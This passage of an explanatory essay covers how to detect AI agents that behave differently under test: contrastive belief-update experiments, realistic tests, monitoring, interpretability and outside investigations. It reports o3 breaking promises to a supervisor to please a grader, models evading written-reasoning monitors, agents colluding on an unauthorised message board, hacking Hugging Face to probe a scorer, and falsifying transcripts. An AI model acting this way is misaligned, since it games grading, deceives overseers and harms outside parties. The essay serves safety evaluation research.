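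*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

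A model that ignored the grader would have no reason to break more promises when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers therefore measured

promises broken if the grader rewards finishing − promises broken if the grader rewards honesty.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. The rates were 40 and 24 per cent for an early version, a difference of 16 percentage points, and 87 and 9 per cent for a late version, a difference of 78 points.

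Telling the model what the grader prefers would have been easier, but the model might have recognised the test. When the researchers stated a preference openly, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the users or OpenAI's leadership because they thought the test rewarded this. The documents also had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because in early experiments models that read about one party's preference assumed that the others shared it.

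To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a chosen party, such as users or the grader. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The researchers also measured trivial choices, such as whether o3 used single or double quotation marks in its code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

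The early and late versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a model that customers used. They also come from programming tasks, where models have the most practice at being graded. But the direction of change is worrying because developers are doing more reinforcement learning. Safety training may not remove the tendency, since a model that correctly guesses what the safety grader wants will score well and so won't be corrected.

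Højmark and colleagues manipulated a model's beliefs much as Pfungst manipulated the cues he gave Clever Hans. But Hans failed when he could not see a questioner, while a capable agent can still do a great deal when it has no grader to please. Its test scores would not show what it would do then.

### Tests drawn from real use

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. The company with the invoices could copy last year's inbox, including the duplicate bills and rude reminders, and let the agent work through it with payments disconnected. This resembles testing a Volkswagen on the road, and it also shows how the agent copes with messy, everyday work.

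A test must not cause the harm it is meant to detect, so part of it has to be fake, and the agent may notice. For example, it may see that no payment ever arrives. A year of ordinary invoices may also contain no good opportunity to steal. The testers then have to invent one, and the invented part is the most likely to look staged.

More realistic tests also carry more risk. AISI's exercise could affect real people because it included a real internet connection, which AISI no longer provides as standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the connection wrongly.

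### Monitoring after release

Monitoring an agent at work avoids the need to imitate real use. Developers commonly have a second AI model read the agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. Monitoring can also catch kinds of misbehaviour that testers never thought of. An agent may still know that it is being monitored and behave differently as a result, but the monitor is present when the agent's actions have real consequences.

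A monitor can act only on what it can detect and interpret. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, that many properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is the need to reason in writing. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning.

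Developers can also search old records for misbehaviour they missed at the time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a quick scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the scan picking out the right transcripts and on one AI model's judgement of others.

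In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, cited these incidents in raising the estimated risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability tools can pick up a model's unwritten suspicions that it is being tested, and suppressing those suspicions shows whether they affect its behaviour. Researchers can also use these tools to look for signs that a model is attending to a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Opus 4.8 that found such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing Fable 5's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores in training.

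This is the closest available equivalent to reading Volkswagen's code, but instead of a written rule, researchers have only signs that they have learned to associate with test awareness. A model may represent a test in a way the tools do not detect. Suppression also alters the model, so testers have to assume that the altered model behaves as the original would if it did not recognise the test. One way to check this assumption would be to compare the two on real tasks, where neither should show test awareness.

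### Outside investigators

Developers have reasons to interpret their own evidence generously, as Volkswagen did. The most detailed outside investigation of AI agents so far concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

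Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

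The investigators' main contribution was to establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of the exercises were impossible, as many as 30 to 40 per cent by the designers' estimate, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out what the flags were without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

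These agents knew they were being tested and still behaved badly. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help one another. The faulty model in the worked example, which always behaves well when it recognises a test, is therefore only one possibility. An agent that cares about its score, for example, may behave worst when it is sure it is being scored.

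OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None covered how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, the two things a customer would most want to know. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the investigators could not question it or run new tests on it because OpenAI had shut it down.

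The investigators did have about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but many were millions of words or word-pieces long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5 per cent of the attackers, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say that it made mistakes they did not notice for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small trials as far as the investigators could tell.

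METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues admit they were aware, while editing the report, that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

Other outside reviewers have had access to less information. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it saw only the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it removed nothing. They expected better terms in future. The researchers in West Virginia, by contrast, needed only a car and a road for their tests, and did not need Volkswagen's permission.
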